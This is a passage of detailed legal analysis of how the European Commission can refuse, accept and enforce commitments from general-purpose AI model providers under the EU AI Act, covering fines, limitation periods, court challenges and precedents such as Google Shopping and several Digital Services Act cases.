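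Alternatively, the Commission may have meant the mitigation measures a provider promises in its commitments. Article 6(2) would then apply both when the provider breaks its commitments and when it keeps them but they don't work. This would fill a gap, but "requested" is an odd word for measures the provider volunteered.

The possible mistake also appears in other languages. The German version, in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), and the Swedish version that the institute publishes both refer to Article 93(3). The German word for "requested", *beantragt*, normally describes something a person has applied for, which fits a provider's proposal slightly better. The Swedish word means "requested", so the German choice may just be a matter of translation.

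The list of reasons for reopening a case is open-ended, so the Commission can reopen one whether the ineffective measures came from its own order or from the provider's commitments.

### Offering commitments after proceedings have begun

A provider whose first offer failed seems able to make another after formal proceedings begin and it faces a possible fine. The new offer must come during the structured dialogue, but the Act does not say that the dialogue must end when proceedings begin.

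Article 6(2) supports this view. It allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks binding commitments. That situation would most naturally arise if the Commission accepted commitments during the proceedings and then closed them.

Much depends on what the case is about:

- If the Commission suspects that the provider has failed to mitigate a systemic risk but has not requested a measure, the AI Office can start or resume the dialogue and the provider can make a new offer.
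- If the provider has disobeyed an order, it is too late for a dialogue about that measure, though not about a different one.
- If the provider has withheld information or refused access to its model, commitments to reduce a risk would not answer the accusation. The Commission could accept them to deal with the risk and continue to pursue a fine.

A provider that wants to make a new offer would do better to ask for a dialogue as soon as proceedings begin, before the Commission has committed itself to a detailed case. Putting the offer only in the written reply would not be enough, because the reply is not part of the dialogue.

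If the Commission accepts a late offer and declares that there are "no further grounds for action", this suggests that the provider no longer faces a fine for what it did earlier. The Commission would then close the proceedings. But the Commission could try to limit the declaration to the future risk, so the provider should settle the wording before it finalises its offer.

The Commission may also be reluctant to accept commitments at this stage. Regulation 1/2003 states in its preamble that commitment decisions are not appropriate in competition cases where the Commission intends to impose a fine. The AI Act contains no such statement, but the Commission could take the same approach, especially if it has already sent preliminary findings and thinks the infringement was serious.

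## How large can the fine be, and do commitments affect it?

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take commitments into account when it sets the amount, but it is debatable whether this includes commitments it rejected. It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking commitments it accepted.

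### What the Commission has to prove

The Commission cannot fine a provider just because it rejected the provider's commitments. It needs one of the four grounds in Article 101(1), and whether it has one depends on what else the provider did.

| What the provider did | Is there a ground for a fine? |
|---|---|
| Made a weak offer but met all its duties | No |
| Failed to mitigate a systemic risk as Article 55 requires | Yes, infringing the Act |
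| Ignored a request for measures that followed the refusal | Yes, failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 |
| Withheld information the Commission had requested, or gave misleading answers | Yes, failing to supply correct and complete information |
| Denied the Commission access to the model for an evaluation | Yes, failing to give access |
| Exaggerated its test results in the offer itself | Possibly, but the ground on misleading information may cover only answers to formal requests |

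The Commission must also find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". The Act defines neither word. In competition law, the EU courts ask whether the company could have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive, and it doesn't matter whether the company knew it was breaking the law. Under a similar test, the Commission could easily show fault if a provider ignored a written order, but fault would be harder to show if the provider had tested its model carefully and still missed a new way to bypass its filter.

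Any warnings the AI Office gives during a structured dialogue also make fault easier to prove. If the Commission rejects a provider's commitments, the provider may therefore be at greater risk of a fine than before the talks, unless it fixes the weakness anyway.

Model providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to fine them only since 2 August 2026. A provider would have a good argument against a fine for conduct that ended before the later date. The Charter of Fundamental Rights rules out a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the EU courts apply this principle to competition fines. If the conduct continued after 2 August 2026, the Commission could fine the provider for at least the later part.

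### The ceiling in figures

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The fixed limit of €15 million is higher below that turnover, and the percentage limit is higher above it.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million | 75% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
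| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The ceiling is therefore highest relative to turnover for small providers. The principle of proportionality should prevent the Commission from fining a small company three quarters of its turnover, but Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for such companies.

The percentage applies to turnover in "the preceding financial year". In competition cases, this normally means the last full year before the Commission's decision, not before the infringement. The same approach would matter for AI companies because they can grow quickly. Under it, if a provider's turnover rose from €5 billion to €20 billion during an investigation, its maximum fine would rise from €150 million to €600 million.

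It is less certain whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* describes fines under the Act as based on the offender's "total worldwide annual group turnover". Competition law takes a similar approach because it fines "undertakings", which can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. Article 101, however, refers to the turnover of "providers". If a subsidiary with a turnover of €500 million belonged to a group with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €15 million based on the subsidiary's turnover and €3 billion based on the group's. The Commission would presumably argue for the group's turnover, since a large company could otherwise lower its maximum fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

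All four grounds for a fine have the same ceiling. As Stan notes, the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing an information request, and in theory that fine could be as large as one for ignoring an order to withdraw a dangerous model. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* gives the ceilings under the Digital Services Act (DSA) as 6% for infringements and 1% for failures involving information. In the European Union's text of Regulation 1/2003, on competition, the corresponding ceilings are 10% and 1%.

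### How the Commission sets the amount

Article 101 sets no minimum fine and no formula for calculating the amount. It requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, with due regard to proportionality and appropriateness. The fine must also be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A fine of €15 million might not dissuade a company with a turnover of €20 billion, because it would be 0.075% of that turnover.

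In the cyberattack filter example, where evaluators bypassed the filter in 40 of 200 attempts, the Commission might look at how much real help the model gave attackers and how many people could use it. It would also consider how long the provider left the weakness open. Unlike the DSA, Article 101 doesn't list repeated infringement as a factor, but the Commission could probably still treat it as more serious.

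The Commission must also consider commitments made "in accordance with Article 93(3)" or in codes of practice. The Act does not specify whether commitments should reduce the fine. A provider that followed the Code of Practice closely and still infringed the Act would expect a lower fine. If a provider signed the Code and ignored it, the Commission might see the signature as proof that the provider knew what it should have done.

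### Can a refused offer reduce the fine?

Whether rejected commitments can reduce the fine depends on what it means to "make" commitments in accordance with Article 93(3). The Commission could argue that a provider has only offered commitments until a decision makes them binding, so a refused offer doesn't count. Otherwise, a provider could submit a weak offer just to get a lower fine.

The wording of the Act seems to favour the provider. Article 93(3), in the European Commission's text, uses the word "commitments" for what the provider offers before any decision. Article 101 refers to commitments "made", not "made binding", and puts them alongside commitments in codes of practice, which are voluntary. If only accepted commitments counted, they would seldom affect a fine for the same risk, because a commitment decision normally ends the matter.

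Even if the provider is right, the Commission only has to consider the offer, and can give it little weight. Much would depend on what the provider did after the refusal. If it installed the stricter filter anyway, it could argue that it had made the infringement shorter and less serious, and duration and seriousness count whether or not the offer does. If it dropped its plans immediately, the offer would mostly be evidence that it knew how to reduce the risk and chose not to.

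### Breaking commitments that the Commission accepted

Under both the DSA and Regulation 1/2003, failing to comply with binding commitments is itself a ground for a fine. Lexgo's *The Commission fines Microsoft 561 million for breaching commitments* reports one such fine under Regulation 1/2003. Article 101 of the AI Act does not include this ground.

Suppose a provider made a binding commitment that no more than 2 of 200 attempts to bypass its filter would succeed, and an independent tester then succeeds 12 times. The Commission could try to fine the provider in several ways:

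- **As an infringement of the Act.** The Commission could argue that breaking a binding decision under Article 93(3) infringes that article. But the article gives the Commission a power and does not expressly place a duty on providers. The DSA and Regulation 1/2003 also list infringements and broken commitments separately, which suggests that the one does not include the other.
- **As a failure to comply with a requested measure.** Commitments do concern measures under Article 93, but the provider offered them and the Commission did not request them. The Implementing Regulation's puzzling reference to measures "requested pursuant to Article 93(3)" gives this argument a little support. However, the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to add a ground to the Act.
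- **As a failure to mitigate the risk under Article 55.** This is a clear ground, but the Commission would have to prove that 12 successes in 200 breached the legal duty, which may be less strict than the commitment.
- **By ordering the same measures first.** The Commission could request the measures under Article 93(1) and fine the provider if it did not comply. This is the safest option legally, but it takes longer and requires an evaluation that supports the order.

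The Court of Justice has long held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, which makes the first two options risky. The legislators also showed that they knew how to write the missing rule. In July 2026 they made broken commitments a ground for fining operators of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, under Article 75c in the European Union's text, but they left Article 101 unchanged. The Commission could reply that those amendments were about AI systems, and that a commitment would hardly be "binding" if a provider could break it without a penalty. But a commitment would still have some effect without a penalty, because the Commission can reopen the case.

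A provider probably could not close the gap by agreeing to pay a fine if it broke its promise, because the power to impose fines has to come from legislation.

This gives the Commission a reason to refuse even a fairly good offer. If an evaluation already supports an order, the Commission can request similar measures under Article 93(1), and it then has a clear ground for a fine if the provider ignores them. Accepting commitments still makes sense when there is no such evaluation, or when the provider offers something the Commission could not order.

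### Periodic penalty payments

As Uuk pointed out, the legislation does not set out when the European Commission could impose periodic penalty payments on a model provider. These payments, which build up until a company complies, appear only once in Article 101, in the sentence on "fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The Commission's Implementing Regulation also mentions them in its rules on time limits.

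Other EU laws are much more explicit. Regulation 1/2003 allows periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover and lists what they can enforce, including binding commitments. Article 76 of the DSA has a similar list. For AI systems, the new Article 75c also covers commitments and sets a limit of 5% per day. If this means 5% of average daily turnover, a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face about €2.7 million a day, or €164 million after 60 days.

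The mention in Article 101 may be left over from an earlier draft or borrowed from another law. The Commission could argue that the mention would be pointless unless the power existed. But paragraph 1 allows only "fines", and paragraph 5, on court review, also refers only to fines. The mention is probably not enough to justify a penalty, since it comes with no rate, list of purposes or starting date.

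The Commission would therefore have to rely on ordinary fines. If a provider ignored an order after its first fine, the Commission could presumably fine it again for the later period. It would have to send new preliminary findings and give the provider at least another 21 days to reply, so pressure through repeated fines would be slow.

### How long the Commission has

Under Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or is repeated, the five years start only when the conduct stops. The period therefore does not start while a provider leaves a dangerous weakness unfixed or keeps ignoring an order.

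Any step the Commission takes to investigate the conduct restarts the five-year limitation period. The regulation specifically includes requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The overall limit is ten years.

Suppose a provider answers an information request on 1 March 2027 with misleading test results for its filter, and the Commission then takes two steps to investigate them. The dates below ignore the detailed counting rules, which could move them slightly.

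| Date | Event | Last day for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The provider sends the misleading results | 1 March 2032 |
| 1 June 2029 | The AI Office invites the provider to a structured dialogue about the filter and the results | 1 June 2034 |
| 3 October 2033 | The Commission requests more information about the results | 1 March 2037 |

The request in October 2033 would have given the Commission until October 2038, but the ten-year limit falls earlier, in March 2037. That limit can move, because time stops running while a court challenge to "the decision of the Commission" is pending. If the Commission imposed a fine in December 2036 and the provider's challenge took 30 months, the limit would move to September 2039. If the court annulled the fine for a procedural mistake, the Commission might still have time to correct it.

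These rules closely follow those in Regulation 1/2003, with some differences that favour the Commission. In competition law, the limitation period for breaches of information requirements is only three years. An investigative step in a competition case also restarts the limitation period only from the day the authority notifies a company involved, a condition the AI rules do not include.

The Commission has five years from the date the decision becomes final to collect a fine (Article 11). Any action to enforce payment restarts this period, and it pauses while the provider has permission to pay later or a court has suspended enforcement. There is no ten-year limit on collection.

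### The Act's other penalties

Article 99 covers penalties for most other breaches of the Act, such as those involving AI systems. Member states set the detailed rules, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows, within maximum amounts that the Act lays down. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists these as:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited AI practices
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of other listed duties
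- €7.5 million or 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The ceiling for model providers is thus the same as the middle level in Article 99. But under Article 99, the maximum for small and medium-sized enterprises is the lower of the two amounts, not the higher. The July 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, for the two lower levels. A small company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000 for a middle-level breach involving an AI system, but up to €15 million for a breach involving a general-purpose model.

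If a company sells a chatbot running on its own model, the AI Office can apply the Article 99 penalties to the chatbot, and the Commission can fine the company under Article 101 for the model. If both fines were for essentially the same failure, the company could argue that the total was disproportionate. Similarly, according to the preamble to the July amendments, authorities should take earlier fines for the same conduct into account where the Act overlaps with the DSA.

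## Can the provider challenge a refusal, an order or a fine in court?

A provider can challenge a fine in court, and can almost certainly challenge an order to change or withdraw its model. It probably can't challenge the refusal of its commitments directly, but when it challenges the order that follows, it can argue that the refusal was wrong. Going to court does not suspend an order, so a provider could win its case after the model has become obsolete.

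### Where to sue, and by when

Companies bring these cases before the General Court and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), in the European Union's (2012) text, a company can challenge an act addressed to it. It can argue that the Commission:

- had no power to act
- broke an essential procedural requirement
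- infringed the Treaties or another rule of law, such as the AI Act
- misused its powers.

The provider has two months to bring a challenge, counted from the day the Commission notifies it of the act. The court's procedural rules add ten days for distance. If the Commission notified an order on Monday 1 March 2027, the provider would have until Tuesday 11 May.

Missing the deadline can also weaken a later case, because the EU courts normally treat an unchallenged decision as final. If a provider ignores an order to withdraw its model and argues only after being fined that the order was unlawful, the court might well rule that it should have challenged the order within two months. The safest course is to count the two months from the day the order arrives, even if the Commission calls it a "request".

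### The *IBM* test

In December 1980, after investigating for several years, the Commission told IBM that it had opened competition proceedings. It also sent IBM a statement of objections, which is similar to preliminary findings under the AI Act. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul both. It argued, among other things, that the objections were too unclear to answer and that most of the conduct had taken place outside the European Community.

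In *Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81* (1981), the Court of Justice dismissed the action without considering these arguments. It held that a company can challenge only a measure that has binding legal effects and distinctly changes the company's legal position, whatever the Commission calls the measure. In a procedure with several stages, the company normally has to wait for the final decision, but it can then raise any mistakes the Commission made at earlier stages.

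The Court reasoned that if it ruled earlier, judges would have to decide questions on which the Commission had not yet taken a position. It recognised one exception for a step that has binding effects and ends a special procedure separate from the main one. It left open whether a company could sue early over a measure that lacked "even the appearance of legality".

Apparently no court has ruled yet on any of the AI Act measures below, so "settled" here means that the Act itself or case law on a very similar measure gives the answer.

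| Measure | Can the provider challenge it directly? | Settled or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of commitments | Probably not | Inferred from anti-dumping law |
| Request for access to a model | Almost certainly | Inferred from *IBM* and the Implementing Regulation |
| Request for measures | Almost certainly | Inferred from *IBM* and the fine for non-compliance |
| Interim measure | Almost certainly | Inferred from *IBM* and competition practice |
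| Opening of proceedings, or preliminary findings | No | Settled in competition law |
| Commitment decision | Yes, but with little chance of success | Inferred from *IBM* |
| Fine | Yes | Settled by Article 101(5) of the AI Act |

### A refused offer

The closest precedent comes from anti-dumping law, which lets the EU put duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices. Nashua, an American company, bought photocopiers from the Japanese manufacturer Ricoh and sold them under its own brand. In December 1986 it offered to limit its exports to the European Community to 48,536 machines a year for five years. The Commission rejected the offer in January 1987, and a month later the Council imposed a 20% duty.

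Nashua challenged both the refusal and the duty. The Court of Justice held in *Judgment of the Court* (1990) that Nashua could not challenge the refusal directly. The refusal was only an intermediate step, because the Commission could still change its mind and the Council could decide against a duty. But the Court did examine the refusal as part of the case against the duty, and it accepted the Commission's reasons for generally turning down offers from importers.

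The Court of Justice's *Report for the Hearing* (1990) records that the Commission first thought Nashua's action against the refusal was probably admissible. The Commission later argued that the action was inadmissible because either a revised undertaking or a duty always follows a refusal.

Under the AI Act, however, the Commission can refuse an offer and then do nothing, so the provider might never receive a final decision to challenge. The provider could argue that the structured dialogue is a special procedure that ends with the refusal, so the exception in *IBM* applies. It could also point out that the Council, not the Commission, had the last word in Nashua's case. Despite these differences, a court would probably still dismiss the action, because a refusal alone does not change the provider's duties.

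A formal rejection decision would probably not change the result. The preamble to the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, makes all Commission decisions under the Act subject to court review, but "in accordance with the TFEU", so the *IBM* test still applies. If the AI Office called an offer too weak in a letter, that letter would be even harder to challenge. Competition Policy International (2018) describes a case about a Commission letter interpreting Telefónica's commitments. The General Court held that "a written expression of opinion or a simple statement of intention" is not a decision that a company can challenge.

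If the Commission does not answer, the provider could formally call on it to act and then sue for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. But Article 93(3) of the AI Act does not oblige the Commission to accept an offer, so the provider could at most hope for an answer.

### Access, orders and interim measures

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation treats a request for access to a model as a decision, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Similarly, in competition law, a decision demanding information must tell the company that it can ask the EU courts for review. Waiting to challenge the final decision would be little use to a provider whose model weights the evaluators had already examined. In *Broome and Wellington v Commission* (1998), the court limited challenges during a procedure to measures that "immediately and irreversibly" affect a company's legal position.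 A demand for model weights seems to meet even that strict standard.

The provider's best argument for court review of a request for measures is that the request can compel it to change what it does, for example by withdrawing a model, and the Commission can fine it for refusing. In *IBM*, by contrast, the Court stressed that the statement of objections did not compel IBM to change its marketing practices. The Commission could reply that only the later fine has legal effects, but a provider would then have to disobey an order before a court could review it.

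An interim measure can keep a model off the market immediately, and its effects may last. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that Meta has to restore rival AI assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp for up to three years. A provider should be able to challenge a measure even if it is temporary. In 2001 the President of the General Court suspended an interim measure that would have forced IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, to license its data structure to competitors.

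A provider challenging an interim measure could also argue that the Commission had no power to adopt Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation, the measure's legal basis. The deadline for challenging the regulation directly has passed, but a company can still contest a general rule through a "plea of illegality" when the Commission applies the rule to that company. Technius, an online platform operator, made such a plea against part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026).

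### Proceedings, commitment decisions and fines

Under *IBM*, a company cannot separately challenge the opening of proceedings or preliminary findings, at least in competition cases, and the AI Act's procedure is similar enough for the same rule to apply. A provider that thinks the Commission has shown it too little of the file also has to wait for the final decision. In *Cimenteries CBR SA, Blue Circle Industries plc* (1992), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) treated a refusal of full access as a preparatory step, which the companies could raise in a challenge to the final decision.

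The provider can challenge a commitment decision because the decision changes its legal position, but the provider would usually be contesting terms it had offered itself. It would have a better case if the Commission had made different terms binding.

A fine is the simplest case, because Article 101 expressly provides for court review. X and Elon Musk are challenging a decision the Commission adopted against them under the DSA on 5 December 2025. Their cases were still pending in September 2026, when the United States applied to intervene to support them (US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026)).

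### How closely the court reviews a decision

The General Court reviews the Commission's decision rather than deciding from scratch whether a model is dangerous. Following *Alrosa*, it would probably leave complex technical judgments to the Commission unless they were manifestly wrong. But it checks more strictly whether the Commission followed the procedure, got its facts right and interpreted the law correctly.

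For the filter that evaluators bypassed in 40 of 200 attempts, the court would be reluctant to decide whether 2 bypasses in 200 would be a better target than 5. It could check whether all 40 attempts really succeeded, and whether the Commission had ignored contrary test results or ordered a new filter without hearing the provider. The Commission sometimes loses such cases, at least in part. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reports one example under the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

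The court has more power over fines. Article 261 TFEU (European Union, 2016) allows a regulation to give the court "unlimited jurisdiction" over penalties, and Article 101(5) of the AI Act does so. If the Commission imposed a fine of €60 million, the court could reduce it to €40 million or raise it to €80 million.

The court does not have this power over orders. It can annul an order to withdraw a model, but it cannot replace it with a requirement to improve a filter. The Commission could later issue a new order that avoided the mistake that led to the annulment.

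### Suspending an order

Under Article 278 TFEU, a court challenge does not suspend the contested measure, but the court can order suspension if the circumstances require it. Article 279 also allows the court to order "any necessary interim measures", so the provider could ask for something narrower than full suspension, such as permission to keep serving hospitals that already use the model.

A provider that wants the Court to suspend a measure has to challenge that same measure. Nashua asked the Court to suspend the 20% duty in its case against the refusal of its offer, but the judge could not because the duty and the refusal were separate measures from different institutions (*Nashua Corporation and Others v Commission and Council*). A provider that sues only over the refusal of its commitments would likewise be unable to have a later order suspended in that case.

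The President of the General Court (2024) set out the conditions for suspension in a case that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, brought under the DMA. The company must show that its case is plausible at first sight and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The harm must be probable or imminent, and the company must support its claims with detailed documents. Where necessary, the judge also weighs the competing interests.

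ByteDance argued that it would have to reveal how it profiles users and that restrictions on combining data could cause "existential" harm to a new business. The President found that ByteDance had not shown urgency, partly because it had referred to its secrets only in general terms, and refused to suspend the decision. A strong argument that a decision is unlawful cannot make up for a lack of urgency, because a company has to meet both conditions. In September 2026 Poland failed to stop the provisional application of a trade agreement, again because it had not sufficiently shown serious and irreparable damage (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application*, 2026).

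A provider trying to stop the Commission from accessing its model weights would face a similar difficulty. In ByteDance's case, the President noted that giving information to the Commission does not disclose it to competitors, because officials have a duty of professional secrecy. The provider would need evidence of a specific danger, such as an outside expert's poor security.

The harm from a withdrawal is easier to see, but it may still not be irreparable, because money can usually compensate for lost sales later. A small company could argue that it would go bankrupt before then. A subsidiary of a large group would find this harder to argue because, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU*, the judge can take the group's characteristics into account. If the Commission had good evidence that criminals were using the model to attack hospitals, the public interest would also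 weigh heavily against suspending the withdrawal.

### When the lawsuit outlasts the model

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the Commission orders a provider to withdraw a model. On 15 March the provider sues and asks the court to suspend the order. It had planned to replace the model that December.

The President took 81 days to decide ByteDance's application, and Poland waited 142 days for its ruling. At those speeds, the provider would have an answer between early June and early August. It could ask for immediate suspension until then, as ByteDance did in case the ruling came too late, but the judge has discretion over that too.

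The General Court can also decide the main case quickly. It decided ByteDance's challenge in eight months under its expedited procedure, according to Lawyers Week. At that pace, the provider would get its judgment in mid-November, a few weeks before the planned replacement. Without the expedited procedure, it could wait much longer. Technius brought its case in 2024 and received a judgment on 14 October 2026, at least 21 months later. A wait that long would push the provider's judgment to December 2028 at the earliest, a year after it had planned to retire the model.

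A late judgment could still be useful if the Commission had similar concerns about the provider's next model. The provider might have to show that it still had an interest in the case, an issue that InfoEUROPA lists in Technius's case. It could also claim damages from the EU, and Article 268 TFEU gives the Court jurisdiction over such claims. But it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law that caused its loss. An ordinary mistake in a difficult technical assessment might not be enough.

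Most providers therefore probably have a better chance of keeping their model on the market at the hearing before the order than in a lawsuit afterwards, and they can use the same evidence again in court.

### Challenges by other companies

A competitor or customer that wants to contest a decision to accept commitments or close a case normally has to show that the decision concerns it directly and individually, because the Commission does not address these decisions to outsiders. One of thousands of customers is unlikely to meet this test. The Court of First Instance (1994) accepted that Air France met it when the airline challenged a Commission statement that a merger fell outside EU merger rules.

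A downstream provider whose complaint led to formal proceedings has a fairly good argument that it can challenge the decision to close them, because the Commission must let it comment first. In competition law, complainants can challenge the rejection of their complaint. Agria Polska and others did so after complaining about 13 producers and distributors of pesticides and similar products, but the General Court dismissed their action. The complainant has to wait for the closing decision, because the Court of First Instance ruled in a case involving the broadcaster TV5 that a letter giving the Commission's provisional view cannot be challenged.

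A challenger who gets into court still faces limited review. Müller (2016), in *Morningstar v Commission*, describes the first EU ruling on a claim that accepted commitments were insufficient. Morningstar challenged Thomson Reuters' commitments, and the General Court upheld them. The court reviewed the Commission's forward-looking assessment only for manifest errors, and Müller notes that the commitments' later effects on the market were irrelevant. A competitor therefore could not win simply by showing that a model's new filter had failed after the decision.

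Customers have a more encouraging precedent if commitments interfere with their contracts. In 2020 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision that made the film studio Paramount's commitments binding, because the Commission had not respected the contractual rights of broadcasters such as Canal+. A company could rely on that judgment if a model provider promised the Commission that it would cut off access the company had already paid for.

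## What happened when the Commission refused commitments under other EU laws?

The best-documented refusal comes from the *Google Shopping* competition case. Google made three offers in ten months, and the Commission publicly welcomed the third before turning it down. Almost three years later, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), there appears to be no public case of the Commission refusing a platform's whole offer, or of a platform breaking binding commitments. But the Commission has accepted commitments on one part of a case and fined the same company over another part.

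### Google's three offers

The case was about services that compare prices across online shops. Google displayed its own service prominently on its general results pages but showed rival services there only as ordinary search results. According to the *Judgment of the General Court* (2021), companies, trade associations and consumer groups started complaining in November 2009. The Commission opened proceedings on 30 November 2010.

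On 13 March 2013 the Commission sent Google a preliminary assessment of its concerns. Google disagreed with the legal analysis but made its first offer three weeks later. According to the legal publisher Practical Law, Google proposed that for five years it would label the links to its own specialised services, separate them clearly from ordinary results and display links to three rival services.

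The Commission asked other companies and interested groups to comment on this offer, then told Google to improve it, according to the European consumer organisation BEUC (2014). Google submitted a revised version on 21 October 2013. The Commission consulted the complainants and others again, and on 20 December Joaquín Almunia, its vice-president for competition, publicly called the new proposals unacceptable.

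Google made its third offer on 31 January 2014. It promised to choose the three rivals by an objective method and display them comparably to its own services, according to a summary of the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2014) press release. The Commission said this offer could address its concerns. Some journalists thought the case was over, and The Next Web titled its article *Google finally settles its antitrust case in the EU* (2014).

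But the Commission had not yet made the offer binding, and it had promised to hear the complainants first. Between May and August 2014 it wrote to tell them that it intended to reject their complaints. Nineteen replied, and after analysing their comments, the Commission told Google on 4 September that it could not accept the commitments, essentially because it now considered them insufficient to solve the competition problems. It later explained the refusal in fifteen recitals of its final decision.

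The Commission then went back to the ordinary procedure for proving an infringement. It sent Google a statement of objections on 15 April 2015, more than seven months after the refusal. Google replied on 27 August, more than four months later, whereas an AI provider may get as little as 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The Commission sent further objections in July 2016 and pointed Google to more evidence in February 2017. It decided on 27 June 2017 that Google had abused its dominant position in 13 countries.

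In 2021 the General Court annulled the part of the decision on competition between general search engines but upheld the full fine (General Court of the European Union's *The General Court largely dismisses Google’s action* (2021)). The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 10 September 2024. That appeal was about whether Google had abused its position, so the General Court's ruling on the failed commitments still stands.

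### Why the talks did not protect Google from a fine

Google argued that the Commission should not have fined it at all. Under the preamble to Regulation 1/2003, commitments are unsuitable where the Commission intends to impose a fine, so Google said that starting a commitments procedure implied that the case did not call for a fine.

The General Court of the European Union rejected this. It noted that under Article 9 the Commission "may" make commitments binding, so it does not have to finish a commitments procedure it has started. It can return to the ordinary procedure, where it has the power to fine, if the offer is too weak, if the problem turns out to be larger than it first thought, or if it decides that a finding of infringement would be better for competition policy.

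Google and an industry association that supported it also seemed to rely on legitimate expectations, a principle of EU law that protects people who trusted an authority's assurances. The Court held that the principle requires "precise assurances", and that starting a commitments procedure is only a provisional choice. Google also claimed that, during the case, the Commission had said it could not require the changes it later ordered. The Commission disputed this, and the Court held that any such view could only have been provisional.

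Most of this reasoning would apply to AI providers, since Article 93(3) of the AI Act also uses the word "may". Their case would be slightly weaker than Google's, because the AI Act has no equivalent of that preamble passage. If an official in a structured dialogue says that an offer looks promising, the provider should not treat this as protection against a fine.

Google also asked the Court to exclude the period of negotiations, from May 2012 to March 2015, from the duration of the infringement. The Court refused because Google had continued the conduct throughout.

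The time spent in talks increased Google's fine. The Commission took 10% of Google's relevant revenue in 2016, multiplied it by the number of years the infringement had lasted in each country, added another 10% of that revenue, and multiplied the total by 1.3. Each extra year therefore added 13% of a year's relevant revenue to the fine. In countries where the conduct lasted for the whole period of talks, that period added more than a third of a year's relevant revenue. Duration also counts under the AI Act, so a provider that leaves a weak safeguard in place while it negotiates similarly risks a larger fine.

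The Court also found that Google had acted intentionally from the start, and that this was even clearer after March 2013, when the Commission explained its concerns in the preliminary assessment.

Google asked the Court to treat its three offers as a mitigating circumstance. The Commission replied that the offers had not helped it to establish the infringement. The Court accepted in principle that "serious commitments" capable of ending the competition problems could justify a lower fine. But it gave Google no reduction, because many complainants had criticised the offers and Google admitted that they differed appreciably from what the final decision required.

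This supports the view that refused commitments can count when the Commission sets a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act. The argument may seldom succeed, since the Commission will usually accept an offer that would solve the problem. It would matter most if the Commission refused a good offer because it wanted to establish an infringement as a precedent. In that case, the provider should keep the test results that show its measures would have worked.

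After the Commission refused a joint offer from De Beers and Alrosa, De Beers settled with a stricter one. Nashua faced an import duty within about a month of the Commission refusing its offer.

### Commitments and fines under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is closer to the AI Act in that it requires very large platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks, much as Article 55 of the AI Act requires of providers of the most capable models. The Commission has now closed all or part of several DSA cases, and these show when it tends to accept commitments.

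#### TikTok Lite

The quickest case concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that rewarded users for activities such as watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024, and TikTok voluntarily suspended the rewards programme right afterwards, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*. TikTok then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that would circumvent the withdrawal. The Commission made both promises binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening proceedings (European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024)).

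TikTok gave up the whole programme, so the Commission did not need to judge whether a new safeguard would work. An AI provider could do something similar by permanently removing a single risky feature. Withdrawing the model itself would cost much more, and few providers would offer that.

#### TikTok and X on the same day

On 5 December 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from TikTok and fined the social network X. Both cases concerned advertising repositories, which are searchable databases of the adverts on a platform. The case against X also covered its misleading blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data.

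The Commission issued preliminary findings in May 2025, and TikTok's commitments addressed every concern in them, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. For example, TikTok promised to include the full content of each advert in its advert database and to update the database more quickly. The commitments last for five years (MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026)).

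The Commission fined X €120 million, in the first non-compliance decision under the DSA according to Chan's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*. A senior EU official contrasted this with the TikTok case, where the Commission accepted commitments, saying that the main goal was compliance and "not to impose fines at all costs" (Agence Europe's *European Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency of its advertising repository*). The contrast suggests that a company's willingness to change matters a good deal, but the cases are not fully comparable because X faced two accusations that TikTok's decision did not cover.

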